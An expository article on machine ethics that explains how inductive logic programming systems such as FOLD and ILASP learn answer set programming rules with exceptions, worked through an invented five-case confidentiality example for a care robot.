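# Learning ethical rules with exceptions through answer set programming

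## Ethical rules, exceptions and logic programs

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to build machines able to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Some systems follow rules of conduct that a programmer wrote by hand, while others learn the rules from judged cases. A person describes situations and gives a verdict on each, and the program searches for general rules that reproduce the verdicts. Some of these learning systems produce logic programs, which are lists of if-then rules that allow exceptions and that a person can read and a computer can reason with.

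Most organisations that might deploy an ethical machine already have a written code of ethics, but these codes rarely settle particular cases. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, took their examples from one company's code for customer service. Its confidentiality clause restricts a customer's identity and information to a "need-to-know" basis, among the people responsible for resolving the customer's concern, but doesn't specify who needs to know what. The company also promises correspondence that is "easy to understand, professional and accurate", but the clause gives managers no procedure for checking a particular letter. Whether an action is ethical also depends on context. In one of the paper's cases, an employee tells a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials. The remark is assumed to be true, and honesty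 is normally a reason to tell the truth, but Dyoub and colleagues judge it unethical because it is unprofessional to talk badly of a competitor.

The principle should come with intermediate rules specific enough to apply to a case like the letter on the manager's desk. In a second paper, *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) argue that experts cannot write all of these rules, because nobody can foresee every situation that a principle will have to cover. They propose letting a program generalise from cases that a person has judged.

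A rule learned from ten cases may give the wrong answer on the eleventh, often because that case has a feature that overrides the rule without refuting it. A default rule holds unless an exception applies, and Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, treat it as common understanding that ethical rules are of this kind. The standard example is lying, which is generally prohibited but is right in particular situations where telling the truth would violate another duty. They do not argue for the view at length, and some philosophers would resist it. Particularists hold that morality rests on individual cases and not on general principles, so a particularist could accept every exception on a list and deny that the list ever ends. If the list never ends, learned rules only summarize the cases judged so far, and any new case may change them. Such rules have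 a weaker status than moral principles are supposed to have, though they may be adequate for a chatbot.

A contrary case is a judged case whose verdict contradicts the conclusion drawn from the current rules. A learner can handle one by adding an exception to a rule, so that disclosing a private matter is wrong *unless a life is in danger*, or by describing actions with numbers and moving a threshold. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson used the numerical approach in their systems MedEthEx and GenEth. In these systems, an integer called the duty differential measures how much more or less one action satisfies a duty than the alternative does. Under a learned principle, an action is preferable once its differentials reach certain lower bounds.

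### Five cases about confidentiality

These methods can be compared on one small invented example. No published system learned from it, and its verdicts are stipulated rather than based on findings about what people believe. In the example, a care robot looks after the residents of a home. A resident has told the robot something, and someone else now asks it to disclose what the resident said.

| Case | Private matter | Danger to life | Help already on the way | Disclosing is |
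|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | wrong |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | not wrong |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | wrong |
| 4 | no | no | no | not wrong |
| 5 | no | no | yes | not wrong |

Case 1 is the ordinary rule of confidentiality. Case 2 is an exception, where, for example, the resident has told the robot about an overdose and telling a nurse could save a life. In case 3 an ambulance is already coming, so disclosure is no longer needed for that purpose and the ordinary rule applies again. Cases 4 and 5 prevent overgeneralisation. Without case 4, a learner could conclude from case 1 that disclosure is wrong whenever there is no danger and no help on the way, even if the information isn't private. Without case 5, it could conclude from case 3 that disclosure is wrong whenever help is on the way, even if the information isn't private, such as a remark about the weather.

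### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that outputs logical rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define its most common form by three inputs. The background knowledge *B* holds the facts and rules that the learner has before it sees any examples. The positive examples *E⁺* are statements that ought to come out true, and the negative examples *E⁻* are statements that ought not to. The output is a hypothesis *H*, a set of rules that must meet two conditions:

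- *H* is complete: for every *e* in *E⁺*, *H* ∪ *B* ⊨ *e*.
- *H* is consistent: for every *e* in *E⁻*, *H* ∪ *B* ⊭ *e*.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". In words, the hypothesis and the background knowledge together must yield every positive example and no negative one.

For the care robot, the background knowledge lists what is true in each case:

```
disclosure(c1).  private(c1).
disclosure(c2).  private(c2).  danger(c2).
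disclosure(c3).  private(c3).  danger(c3).  help_coming(c3).
disclosure(c4).
disclosure(c5).  help_coming(c5).
```

The positive examples are `wrong(c1)` and `wrong(c3)`. The negative examples are `wrong(c2)`, `wrong(c4)` and `wrong(c5)`. A hypothesis consists of rules in the form `head :- body`, where the sign `:-` reads as "if", a comma as "and", and a capital letter such as `X` stands for any case whatever. Cropper and Dumančić test a handful of candidate rules against their own toy data to show how the two conditions work, and the same exercise is instructive here. (For now, `not danger(X)` can be read as "there is no sign of danger in X".)

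| Hypothesis | Cases it makes wrong | Complete? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wrong(X) :- disclosure(X).` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | no |
| `wrong(X) :- private(X).` | 1, 2, 3 | yes | no |
| `wrong(X) :- help_coming(X).` | 3, 5 | no | no |
| `wrong(X) :- private(X), help_coming(X).` | 3 | no | yes |
| `wrong(X) :- private(X), not danger(X).` | 1 | no | yes |
| the last two rules together | 1, 3 | yes | yes |

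So a hypothesis that fits all five verdicts exists. It needs two rules, and one of them needs the word "not".

General rules cannot fit these facts without "not". Rules that lack it fire whenever certain facts are present, and no further fact can stop them. Case 2 has every recorded fact of case 1 plus one more, so any such rules that make case 1 wrong also make case 2 wrong, and the hypothesis is inconsistent. Cropper and Dumančić give the textbook version of this problem. Alvin, Betty and Charlie are birds and fly, while Doris is a penguin, hence a bird, and does not fly. With "not", a learner can produce `flies(A) :- bird(A), not penguin(A)`.

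There are two ways around the argument, but both have drawbacks. A learner could memorise the cases and output the bare statements `wrong(c1)` and `wrong(c3)`, which fit all five cases but cannot be used to judge a sixth. Users can prevent this through mode declarations, the templates that fix which predicates may appear in the heads and bodies of learned rules and whether a rule may name an individual case. Alternatively, someone could record absences as facts, for example by writing `no_danger(c1)` into the background knowledge. Some of the customer service cases of Dyoub and colleagues contain such facts, including one that an advertising claim has no supporting evidence. This works, but someone has to list everything that is not happening in every situation.

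The usual argument for using ILP in ethics is that it can generalise from few examples, sometimes from one, when judged ethical cases are scarce, and that its output is legible. A robot that refuses to disclose information, for example, can cite the rule and the facts that led to the refusal. Both advantages depend on a person having supplied good background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić report that ILP is often criticised for relying on hand-crafted background knowledge, and that such knowledge is often difficult and expensive to obtain.

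### Answer set programming

The languages in which an ILP system can write its rules differ in what they do with "not". Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic programming language whose rules can depend on something not being known. A typical ASP rule has the form

```
h :- b1, ..., bn, not c1, ..., not cm.
```

and its head `h` holds if all of `b1` to `bn` hold and none of `c1` to `cm` can be derived. A rule with no body is a fact, such as `private(c1).` A rule with no head is a constraint: the conditions in its body must never hold all at once.

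The operator `not` is negation as failure, so `not danger(d)` holds when the program cannot derive `danger(d)`. Even if `danger(d)` is not listed as a fact, the program may derive it from a rule. For example, if the program contains the rule `danger(X) :- overdose(X).` and the fact `overdose(d).`, then `danger(d)` is derivable and `not danger(d)` fails.

Here is a complete program for a single request `d`:

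```
private(d).
wrong(X) :- private(X), not danger(X).
```

The matter is private, nothing yields danger, and so the program concludes `wrong(d)`. Now add one fact and leave the rest alone:

```
private(d).
danger(d).
wrong(X) :- private(X), not danger(X).
```

The program no longer derives `wrong(d)` because it gained information, not because anyone edited or deleted a rule. Reasoning is non-monotonic when adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Classical first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is monotonic, so whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

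Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2011), in *Origins of Answer-Set Programming*, explain why researchers wanted to give that property up. Knowledge of the world nearly always has gaps, so people act on rules that typically work, without checking every conceivable precondition. If the situation turns out to be exceptional, they take the conclusion back. First-order logic has no default rules and no obvious way to simulate them. One could write the confidentiality rule in it with "and there is no danger" as an ordinary condition, but the rule would then apply only after someone had proved that there was no danger.

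The solutions of an ASP program are its answer sets. An answer set is a self-consistent set of facts that follows from the program under its own assumptions about what is not known. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz made this precise in 1988, under the name "stable models", and for ordinary rules the definition amounts to a test that one can do by hand. First replace the variables by the individuals in the program, here only `d`. Then pick a candidate set *S* and do the following:

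1. Delete every rule that contains `not p` for some `p` in *S*.
2. Strike out the remaining `not` conditions.
3. Derive everything that follows from what is left.

*S* is an answer set if step 3 returns exactly *S*. The first program above, the one without the danger fact, can be tested with three candidates. For *S* = {`private(d)`, `wrong(d)`}, danger is absent from *S*, so the rule remains as `wrong(d) :- private(d)`, and the derivation yields `private(d)` and `wrong(d)`, which matches *S*. For *S* = {`private(d)`}, the same rule remains and yields `wrong(d)`, which is not in *S*, so this candidate fails. For *S* = {`private(d)`, `danger(d)`}, step 1 deletes the rule, and the derivation yields only `private(d)`. This candidate fails because nothing in the program derives `danger(d)`. So the program has one answer set, and disclosure is wrong in it.

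Some programs have several answer sets. Suppose the robot must either disclose or refuse when it receives a request:

```
request(d).
disclose(X) :- request(X), not refuse(X).
refuse(X)   :- request(X), not disclose(X).
```

Each of the last two rules applies if the other does not, which gives one answer set with `disclose(d)` and another with `refuse(d)`. If we combine this program with the first confidentiality program, in which disclosure is wrong, and add the constraint `:- disclose(X), wrong(X).`, only the answer set with `refuse(d)` remains. Adding `danger(d)` restores both answer sets, because disclosure is then not wrong, so the robot may disclose but does not have to. If the care home also insisted that the robot never refuse a request, it could add `:- refuse(X).`, but the program would then have no answer set for the private matter without danger, because the robot cannot satisfy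 both demands.

When a program can have several answer sets, it is harder to define what it means for a hypothesis to cover an example. For instance, it is not obvious whether `refuse(d)` counts as true in the program with two answer sets. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, distinguish brave learners, which require an example to hold in at least one answer set, from cautious learners, which require it to hold in every one. They report that neither kind can learn every ASP program and that a general learner has to combine the two. The distinction does not affect the verdicts on the five confidentiality cases, because each hypothesis in the table above has exactly one answer set when combined with the background knowledge.

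ASP also has a stronger negation, written with a minus sign. *Controlled Natural Language Processing as Answer Set Programming* (2014) contains the rule `successful(X) :- student(X), work(X), not absent(X).`, under which a student who works counts as successful unless the program can show that the student was absent. With `-absent(X)` in place of `not absent(X)`, the program would need positive information that the student was present. If the care robot's rule used `-danger(X)`, the robot could not conclude that a disclosure was wrong without first establishing that no life was at risk. The choice of negation therefore affects which kind of mistake the robot tends to make when it lacks information.

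### A short history

Non-monotonic reasoning became a field of its own in 1980, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a double issue to it. According to Marek and colleagues, the early logics were hard to compute with, and by the early 1990s many researchers doubted they would ever be practical. ASP grew out of the attempt to build working systems, and two 1999 papers presented it as a way of programming. ILP got its name in 1991, when Stephen Muggleton founded the field.

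Researchers first applied ILP and ASP to machine ethics separately. According to Dyoub and colleagues, the Andersons were using ILP in 2004 to learn which of two actions is preferable in a dilemma, in a system called W.D. that followed the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of several competing duties. MedEthEx (2005) applied ILP to medical ethics, EthEl (2008) to reminding elderly patients to take their medication, and GenEth (2014) to dilemmas in general. Meanwhile, other researchers wrote ethical theories in ASP by hand, as Jean-Gabriel Ganascia did for the rules of lying in 2007. In 2019 Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, at the universities of L'Aquila and Bari, combined the two approaches by using ILP to learn ASP rules for judging what customer service staff and chatbots tell customers.

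ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) is a general learner of ASP programs, including those with defaults and exceptions, and has no particular connection with ethics. Mark Law developed its first three versions during his doctorate at Imperial College London, according to the company, also called ILASP, that he later founded to continue the work. The first paper on the system appeared in 2014, and by 2020 Dyoub and colleagues had named it as an immediate next step for their own research.

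## How a contrary case becomes an exception in a rule

Suppose the care robot starts with one rule, `wrong(X) :- private(X).` The rule gives the stipulated verdict on four of the five confidentiality cases, but case 2, where a life is in danger, contradicts it. A person or a program must then change the robot's rules. ASP and related languages offer at least five ways to do this, which differ in how they handle situations where the robot doesn't know whether anyone is in danger, and in how they handle the next contrary case.

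### Five repairs

The plainest repair adds a positive condition that case 1 meets and case 2 does not. The recorded facts cannot supply one, so somebody has to record the absence of danger as a fact:

```
no_danger(c1).
wrong(X) :- private(X), no_danger(X).
```

As with `-danger(X)`, the rule applies only once somebody has ruled out a danger, so the robot would treat news of a resident's divorce as free to share until someone had checked on the resident's health. Negation as failure reverses this:

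```
wrong(X) :- private(X), not danger(X).
```

In case 2 the program fails to derive `wrong(c2)`, and the answer set doesn't show that a confidentiality rule was relevant. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), an ASP engine that works backwards from a query. When a query fails, s(CASP) can return the derivation of its negation, which explains the failure. For `wrong(c2)`, that derivation would lead to the fact `danger(c2)`.

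A third repair gives the exception a name:

```
wrong(X) :- private(X), not ex(X).
ex(X)    :- danger(X).
```

The verdicts are the same as with `not danger(X)`, but the answer set for case 2 now contains `ex(c2)`. The general rule also needs editing only once, because later exceptions can be added as new lines that start with `ex(X) :-`. *PHISHREV+* (2026), a system for detecting phishing, uses this design. A default rule reclassifies a suspected phishing site as legitimate, three other rules can block the default, and a developer can add another blocking rule without changing the rest of the program.

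One can also leave the old rule as it is, write a second rule with the opposite conclusion, and state which of them wins:

```
r1:  wrong(X)  :- private(X).
r2:  -wrong(X) :- danger(X).
     r2 overrides r1.
```

This is a sketch and not plain ASP, which has no "overrides" statement. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, use the same pattern to turn legal, medical and game rules into programs for ErgoAI, a reasoner with built-in support for defeasible rules. Without the last line, an ASP program would derive both `wrong(c2)` and `-wrong(c2)`, which is a contradiction, and it would have no answer set. A programmer can express the priority in plain ASP by adding a condition to `r1`:

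```
wrong(X)     :- private(X), not beaten(r1,X).
-wrong(X)    :- danger(X).
beaten(r1,X) :- danger(X).
```

This repair uses the named exception again, but the program now also derives that disclosing is not wrong. With the other repairs so far, the program only fails to derive that disclosing is wrong.

A common policy gives priority to the more specific rule, meaning the one whose cases are a subset of the other's. Neither `r1` nor `r2` is more specific, because many private matters involve no danger and many dangers aren't private. The author of the rules therefore has to rank them or add `private(X)` to `r2` to make it the more specific one.

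The last repair is a weak constraint, which makes a violation costly instead of forbidden. The care robot chose between disclosing and refusing under the hard constraint `:- disclose(X), wrong(X).` A programmer can keep the original rule word for word and replace that constraint with two weak ones:

```
wrong(X) :- private(X).
:~ disclose(X), wrong(X).   [1@1, X]
:~ refuse(X), danger(X).    [1@2, X]
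```

In `[1@2, X]`, the weight is 1 and the level is 2, and the `X` makes each request count separately. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses such constraints to model obligations that can be overridden. The best answer sets have the smallest total weight of violations, with higher levels taking priority. In case 2, disclosing carries a penalty of 1 at level 1 and refusing a penalty of 1 at level 2, so the robot discloses.

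Strictly speaking, this program still gets case 2 wrong, because it derives `wrong(c2)`. The repair changes what the robot does, and `wrong` now has to mean something like "wrong unless more is at stake". It also goes further than the verdict did. Case 2 says only that the robot may disclose, whereas the weak constraints make refusing the worse option. In exchange the breach of confidence stays on record with a cost attached, which is close to what Ross thought about overridden duties. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes the opposite course and represents obligations and prohibitions as hard constraints that apply only under certain conditions. For the care robot that could be `:- disclose(X), private(X), not danger(X).`

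| Repair | Old text to edit | If danger is unknown | Trace in the answer set for case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive condition | the rule, plus the record of each case | disclosing is not wrong | none |
| `not danger(X)` | the rule | disclosing is wrong | none |
| Named exception | the rule, once | disclosing is wrong | `ex(c2)` |
| Opposing rule with a priority | none, if the language has priorities | disclosing is wrong | `-wrong(c2)` |
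| Weak constraint | the constraint on actions | disclosing is wrong and the robot refuses | `wrong(c2)` and the cost of the violation |

### An exception to the exception

All five repairs break case 3, the one with the ambulance already on its way, which the original rule had right. With a named exception, the correction goes into the exception and leaves the general rule alone:

```
wrong(X) :- private(X), not ex(X).
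ex(X)    :- danger(X), not help_coming(X).
```

The ambulance does not make disclosure wrong. It cancels the exception, and then the ordinary rule of confidentiality applies again. That is why case 5, where help is coming but the matter isn't private, causes no trouble. Exceptions can nest to any depth. Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, illustrate this with birds that fly, penguins that are abnormal birds and don't fly, and "super-penguins" that are abnormal penguins and do. They give each level a predicate of its own, which in the care home would look like this:

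```
ex(X)  :- danger(X), not ex2(X).
ex2(X) :- help_coming(X).
```

With priorities, the author would instead add a rule `r3` that makes disclosing a private matter wrong when help is coming, and rank it above `r2`. With weak constraints, the author would add the condition `not help_coming(X)` to the penalty for refusing.

The two rules that together fitted all five verdicts in the earlier table of hypotheses do without nesting:

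```
wrong(X) :- private(X), not danger(X).
wrong(X) :- private(X), help_coming(X).
```

The flat program and the nested one agree on every combination of the three facts, including those that none of the five cases contains. In the nested program a disclosure is wrong when

private ∧ ¬(danger ∧ ¬help).

The part in brackets fails when there is no danger or when help is coming, so the formula is equivalent to

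(private ∧ ¬danger) ∨ (private ∧ help),

and each half of it is one of the flat rules. The step treats `not` like ordinary negation. That is safe here, because each program has a single answer set for any given list of facts.

The two programs still reach their verdicts for different reasons. In case 3, the flat program classifies disclosure as wrong because the matter is private and help is coming, although help being on its way is not a reason for secrecy. The nested program does so because the matter is private and no exception applies. The nested program is also easier to update. If a sixth case shows that disclosure is not wrong when the resident has agreed to it, the nested program needs one new line, `ex(X) :- consent(X).` The flat program needs `not consent(X)` in both rules. If the programmer forgets to add it to the second, the robot will treat a disclosure as wrong whenever the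 resident has agreed to it and help is coming.

Case 2 alone would not have determined how wide the exception should be, since both `danger(X)` and `danger(X), not help_coming(X)` exempt it. *ABD* (2026), a benchmark for repairing default rules with exceptions, gives better scores to valid repairs that mark fewer individuals as abnormal. That preference would pick the narrower exception, which exempts only case 2, before anyone had judged case 3. This happens to match the stipulated answer. But preferring narrow exceptions is a moral choice as much as a technical one, because it generally leaves the prohibition in force in cases nobody has examined yet.

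### How the FOLD algorithms learn exceptions

Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, automated the named exception. Their algorithm FOLD (First Order Learner of Default) extends FOIL, a rule learner from 1990. FOIL can use negated conditions from the start. Given two flying birds, a cat and a penguin, it learns `fly(X) :- not cat(X), not penguin(X)`, which fits the four examples but would also make a table fly. FOLD therefore looks for a positive default first:

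1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and so covers every case.
2. Add the positive condition that best separates the rightly covered cases from the wrongly covered ones, and repeat as long as some condition helps.
3. If the rule still covers cases it shouldn't, swap the two groups, so that the wrongly covered cases become the positive examples. Run the whole procedure on them, store the result under a new predicate such as `ab0` (for "abnormal"), and add `not ab0(X)` to the rule.
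4. Set aside the positive examples that the finished rule covers and learn another rule for the rest.

Step 3 repeats the whole procedure, so an exception can have its own exceptions. If FOLD finds no pattern in the remaining cases, it treats them as noise and lists them by name.

To rank conditions in step 2, FOLD uses information gain:

gain = *t* × (log₂ *p₁*/(*p₁* + *n₁*) − log₂ *p₀*/(*p₀* + *n₀*))

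Here *p₀* and *n₀* are the numbers of positive and negative examples the rule covers before the new condition is added, *p₁* and *n₁* are the numbers it covers afterward, and *t* is the number of positive examples that stay covered.

No paper runs FOLD on the five confidentiality cases, but the set is small enough to work through by hand. The empty rule covers two positive examples (cases 1 and 3) and three negative ones. Adding `private(X)` leaves two positive and one negative, a gain of about 1.47. Adding either `danger(X)` or `help_coming(X)` instead leaves one of each, a gain of about 0.32. So FOLD picks `private(X)`, which leaves case 2 as the only wrongly covered case.

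One might expect FOLD to turn to exceptions at this point. But `help_coming(X)` holds in case 3 and not in case 2, which gives it a gain of about 0.58, so FOLD adds it as a further condition. The finished rule covers only case 3, and FOLD starts a second rule for case 1. It picks `private(X)` again, finds that no other positive condition helps, swaps the examples and learns that danger is the exception:

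```
wrong(X) :- private(X), help_coming(X).
wrong(X) :- private(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X)   :- danger(X).
```

This is the flat program, except that it refers to `danger` by a new name. Shakerin and colleagues' own example is also flat. They describe super-penguins as birds that can "exceptionally" fly, yet FOLD outputs a separate rule, `fly(X) :- superpenguin(X)`, alongside the exception for penguins. FOLD did learn a nested exception from a mushroom dataset: a mushroom with narrow gills is poisonous unless the gills are crowded, and that exception does not apply if the stalk widens.

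A later version gives a different answer on the confidentiality cases. Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, added a setting called *ratio*. The learner stops adding conditions once the wrongly covered cases number no more than that fraction of the rightly covered ones. The default is 0.5. After `private(X)` there is one wrongly covered case and there are two rightly covered ones, exactly the limit, so FOLD-R++ goes straight to the exception. It has to separate case 2 from cases 1 and 3, and since this version also accepts negated conditions at any stage, it learns:

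```
wrong(X) :- private(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- danger(X), not help_coming(X).
```

That is the nested program. With the ratio at 0, the same algorithm returns the two flat rules. Both programs fit the five verdicts equally well, so the ratio, a training parameter, determines whether case 2 becomes an exception to a general rule of confidentiality. Wang and Gupta introduced the parameter for other reasons. On the Adult census dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, a ratio of 0 produced hundreds of rules in about 10 minutes of training, while a ratio of 0.5 produced 13 rules in about 10 seconds.

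The FOLD algorithms do well on standard benchmarks. Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R, a variant for numerical data, with the established ILP system Aleph on ten datasets. The widest gap was on a set of 125 credit records, where FOLD-R reached 81% accuracy and Aleph 53%. The researchers attribute this difference to four rules with exception predicates. On two datasets where FOLD-R learned no exceptions, the systems' accuracy differed by at most one percentage point.

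The latest version, FOLD-SE, is designed to produce shorter programs. Wang and Gupta report that across 19 datasets it averaged 0.88 accuracy with 4.2 rules. FOLD-R++ reached the same average accuracy with 18.1 rules, and RIPPER, an older rule learner, reached 0.81 with 23.6. On a dataset of brain recordings, however, FOLD-SE was less accurate than FOLD-R++, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.72.

Part of the saving comes from a setting called *tail*, the minimum number of training examples that a rule must cover. The default is 0.5% of the training data. The minimum also applies to exceptions, so with 1,000 judged cases, an exception would have to cover at least five to be kept. This is worrying for a care robot, because overdoses are rare but matter most. A robot that mishandled four overdoses in 1,000 requests and got everything else right would still be 99.6% accurate.

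*Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues, 2025) counts general rules and exception rules separately on 11 datasets. On Adult, Heart and Loan, FOLD-SE produced no exception rules, while FOLD-R++ produced 8, 2 and 29 respectively. The two algorithms' accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on each of these datasets. The study is small, and Wang and Gupta are among its authors, but it suggests that many learned exceptions add little to average accuracy.

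These results are evidence that a program can find exceptions in data without a person pointing them out. The datasets cover subjects such as loans, diseases, mushrooms and the weather, but none contains a moral verdict. Whether a program would find morally relevant exceptions is untested.

### Narrowing a rule and giving it an exception

FOLD-SE's program for the Adult dataset has two rules. One predicts a low income for people who are `not` married and whose capital gains are below a certain amount. The other applies to married people, so `not` here divides the population between the two rules rather than marking an exception. A `not` in a learned rule therefore doesn't show that the learner has found an exception.

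Two checks are more informative. The first is whether any further fact could make a rule stop applying to a case it covers. No further fact could do this to `wrong(X) :- private(X), help_coming(X)`. Its conditions limit which cases it covers, but it has no exceptions among those cases. The rule `wrong(X) :- private(X), not danger(X)` is non-monotonic because it stops applying when the fact `danger(X)` is added.

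The second check is whether someone could add or cancel an exception without changing the general rule. This is easy with `not ex(X)` or with an opposing rule and a priority. With `not danger(X)` it works only for new kinds of danger, because the rule has one fixed exception and no general place for others. An overdose can be added as `danger(X) :- overdose(X)`, but the resident's consent cannot, because consent is not a danger.

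Only some of the rules that published learners produce contain `not`, and only some of those have an exception that passes the second check. In the same paper, FOLD produced a flat rule for super-penguins and a nested exception for mushrooms, so a claim that a system "learns exceptions" has to be checked against the rules it produced.

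## How ILASP searches for a set of rules

FOLD builds a program one condition at a time, whereas ILASP compares whole programs and returns one of the shortest that agree with the examples. Law and colleagues argue against building a program rule by rule in a language with `not`, because a later rule can undo a verdict the learner already had right. Suppose a learner has covered case 3, where an ambulance is on its way, with `wrong :- private, not ex`. If it then adds `ex :- danger` to deal with case 2, it gets case 3 wrong again.

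### The learning task

Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, defines a task by background knowledge *B*, a rule space *S* and two sets of examples, *E⁺* and *E⁻*. The rule space contains every rule that the mode declarations allow, and a hypothesis *H* is any subset of it. An example consists of

- inclusions, the atoms that an answer set must contain,
- exclusions, the atoms that it must not contain, and
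- a context *C*, a small program that applies to this example only.

An answer set *A* extends an example if inclusions ⊆ *A* and exclusions ∩ *A* = ∅. A hypothesis covers a positive example if at least one answer set of *B* ∪ *H* ∪ *C* extends it, and covers a negative example if none does. ILASP looks for a hypothesis that covers every example and has the smallest length |*H*|, counting one literal for each head and one for each condition. (A user can also attach a penalty to an example, which ILASP adds to |*H*| if the hypothesis leaves that example uncovered.)

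Law and colleagues introduced the contexts in *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (2016). They suit judged cases well, because each case can bring its own circumstances without affecting the others. The five confidentiality cases, with `help` short for `help_coming`, look like this:

```
#modeh(wrong).
#modeb(private).   #modeb(danger).   #modeb(help).

#pos(c1, {wrong}, {}, {private.}).
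#pos(c2, {}, {wrong}, {private. danger.}).
#pos(c3, {wrong}, {}, {private. danger. help.}).
#pos(c4, {}, {wrong}, {}).
#pos(c5, {}, {wrong}, {help.}).
```

The `#modeh` line allows `wrong` as a head, and the `#modeb` lines allow the three facts as conditions. ILASP adds the negated version of each condition automatically. All five examples are positive, but the three in which disclosure is not wrong exclude `wrong` instead of including it. The facts no longer name a case, so ILASP can't memorise verdicts by writing `wrong(c1)`.

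### Coverage when there are several answer sets

A positive example needs only one suitable answer set, and this has an awkward consequence. Dreossi, in *Exploring ILASP Through Logic Puzzles Modelling*, uses two dogs to explain it. Scooby, a Great Dane, has long legs, and Muick, a corgi, does not. One candidate rule is `long_legs(X) :- dog(X), not corgi(X).` Another is a choice rule:

```
0 { long_legs(X) } 1 :- dog(X).
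```

The choice rule lets each dog have long legs or not, which gives four answer sets for two dogs. One of the four matches the observations that Scooby has long legs and Muick doesn't, so a brave learner accepts the rule. A cautious learner rejects it because the other three contradict the observations.

The same thing would happen in the care home if the mode declarations allowed choice rules. The single line `0 { wrong } 1.` covers all five examples above, because in every case it has one answer set with `wrong` and one without. It says nothing about confidentiality. A developer can block it with negative examples such as

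```
#neg(n1, {}, {wrong}, {private.}).
```

which means that no answer set for case 1 may lack `wrong`.

Negative examples create a problem of their own. D'Asaro (2026), in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, prints the rule space that ILASP generates from a small set of mode declarations, and it includes constraints, the rules with no head. Suppose a developer had recorded cases 2, 4 and 5 as negative examples, each stating that no answer set may contain `wrong`. Then this program would cover everything:

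```
wrong :- private.
:- danger, not help.
```

The program has four literals, two fewer than any program that states the five verdicts properly. In case 2 the constraint eliminates the only answer set, so no answer set contains `wrong`, and the negative example counts as covered. If a robot ran the program, it would get no answer set when a life was in danger and nobody had called for help.

The positive examples in the listing require an answer set for each case, so constraints cannot help in this way. If `wrong` appears only in heads and there are no choice rules, every hypothesis has at most one answer set per case. The rest of the hand calculation assumes both conditions.

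### The search, step by step

ILASP first generates the rule space. A rule for `wrong` can require each of the three facts, negate it or leave it out, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. They can be combined into 2²⁷ programs, about 134 million, which is a lot for five cases. ILASP doesn't test them one by one. The version called ILASP2i keeps a list of relevant examples, empty at the start, and repeats the following steps:

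1. Find a shortest hypothesis that covers the examples on the list.
2. Test it on all the examples.
3. If it fails on one, add that example to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise return the hypothesis.

Here is the procedure on the five cases, worked by hand and taking the lowest-numbered failure each time:

| Cases on the list | Shortest hypothesis | Literals | Next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
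| none | no rules | 0 | case 1 |
| 1 | `wrong.` | 1 | case 2 |
| 1, 2 | `wrong :- not danger.` | 2 | case 3 |
| 1 to 3 | `wrong :- not danger.` `wrong :- help.` | 4 | case 4 |
| 1 to 4 | `wrong :- private, not danger.` `wrong :- help.` | 5 | case 5 |
| 1 to 5 | `wrong :- private, not danger.` and one more three-literal rule | 6 | none |

Each round starts afresh, so ILASP can discard a rule that looked good earlier. In this example, all five cases end up on the list. When there are hundreds of examples, most are usually left off, because many cases are similar and one of each kind is enough.

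The five-literal program is the shortest that fits cases 1 to 4, and no other program of that length fits them. No single rule can cover both case 1 and case 3, because `private` is the only condition they share and it also holds in case 2. The rule for case 1 needs `not danger` to exclude case 2 and `private` to exclude case 4. The rule for case 3 needs `help` to exclude case 2, and that condition also excludes case 4. The shortest program therefore has one rule of three literals and one of two.

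This program overgeneralises in the way that case 5 prevents, since it classifies even harmless remarks as unethical whenever help is coming. D'Asaro shows the same effect with birds. The learner is given an eagle and a sparrow that have wings and fly, and it infers that all animals fly, because a condition about wings would add a literal to the rule and no example requires it.

Later versions of ILASP translate each failed example into a coverage constraint, a condition on which rules the hypothesis may contain. Of the 27 rules, 8 apply in any given case. A hypothesis covers case 1 exactly when it contains at least one of the 8 rules that apply there, and it covers case 2 exactly when it contains none of the 8 that apply there. Cases 2, 4 and 5 together exclude 18 rules. Of the remaining 9, 2 apply in case 1 and 3 apply in case 3, so the solver only has to choose the shortest pair with one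 rule from each group. It no longer needs to look at the cases themselves, which Law gives as a main advantage when the cases are complicated to check.

### What the shortest program leaves open

Once case 5 is on the list, the rule for case 3 needs a second condition beside `help`, and it can be either `private` or `danger`. That leaves exactly two programs with six literals. The first is the flat program from before:

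```
wrong :- private, not danger.
wrong :- private, help.
```

The other replaces the second rule:

```
wrong :- private, not danger.
wrong :- danger, help.
```

Three combinations of facts occur in none of the five cases. For each, the length of the shortest program that gives a particular verdict shows how strongly the examples and the preference for short programs support it:

| Unseen case | Shortest program that makes disclosing wrong | Shortest program that does not |
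|---|---|---|
| private, no danger, help coming | 6 literals | 7 literals |
| not private, danger, no help | 9 literals | 6 literals |
| not private, danger, help coming | 6 literals | 6 literals |

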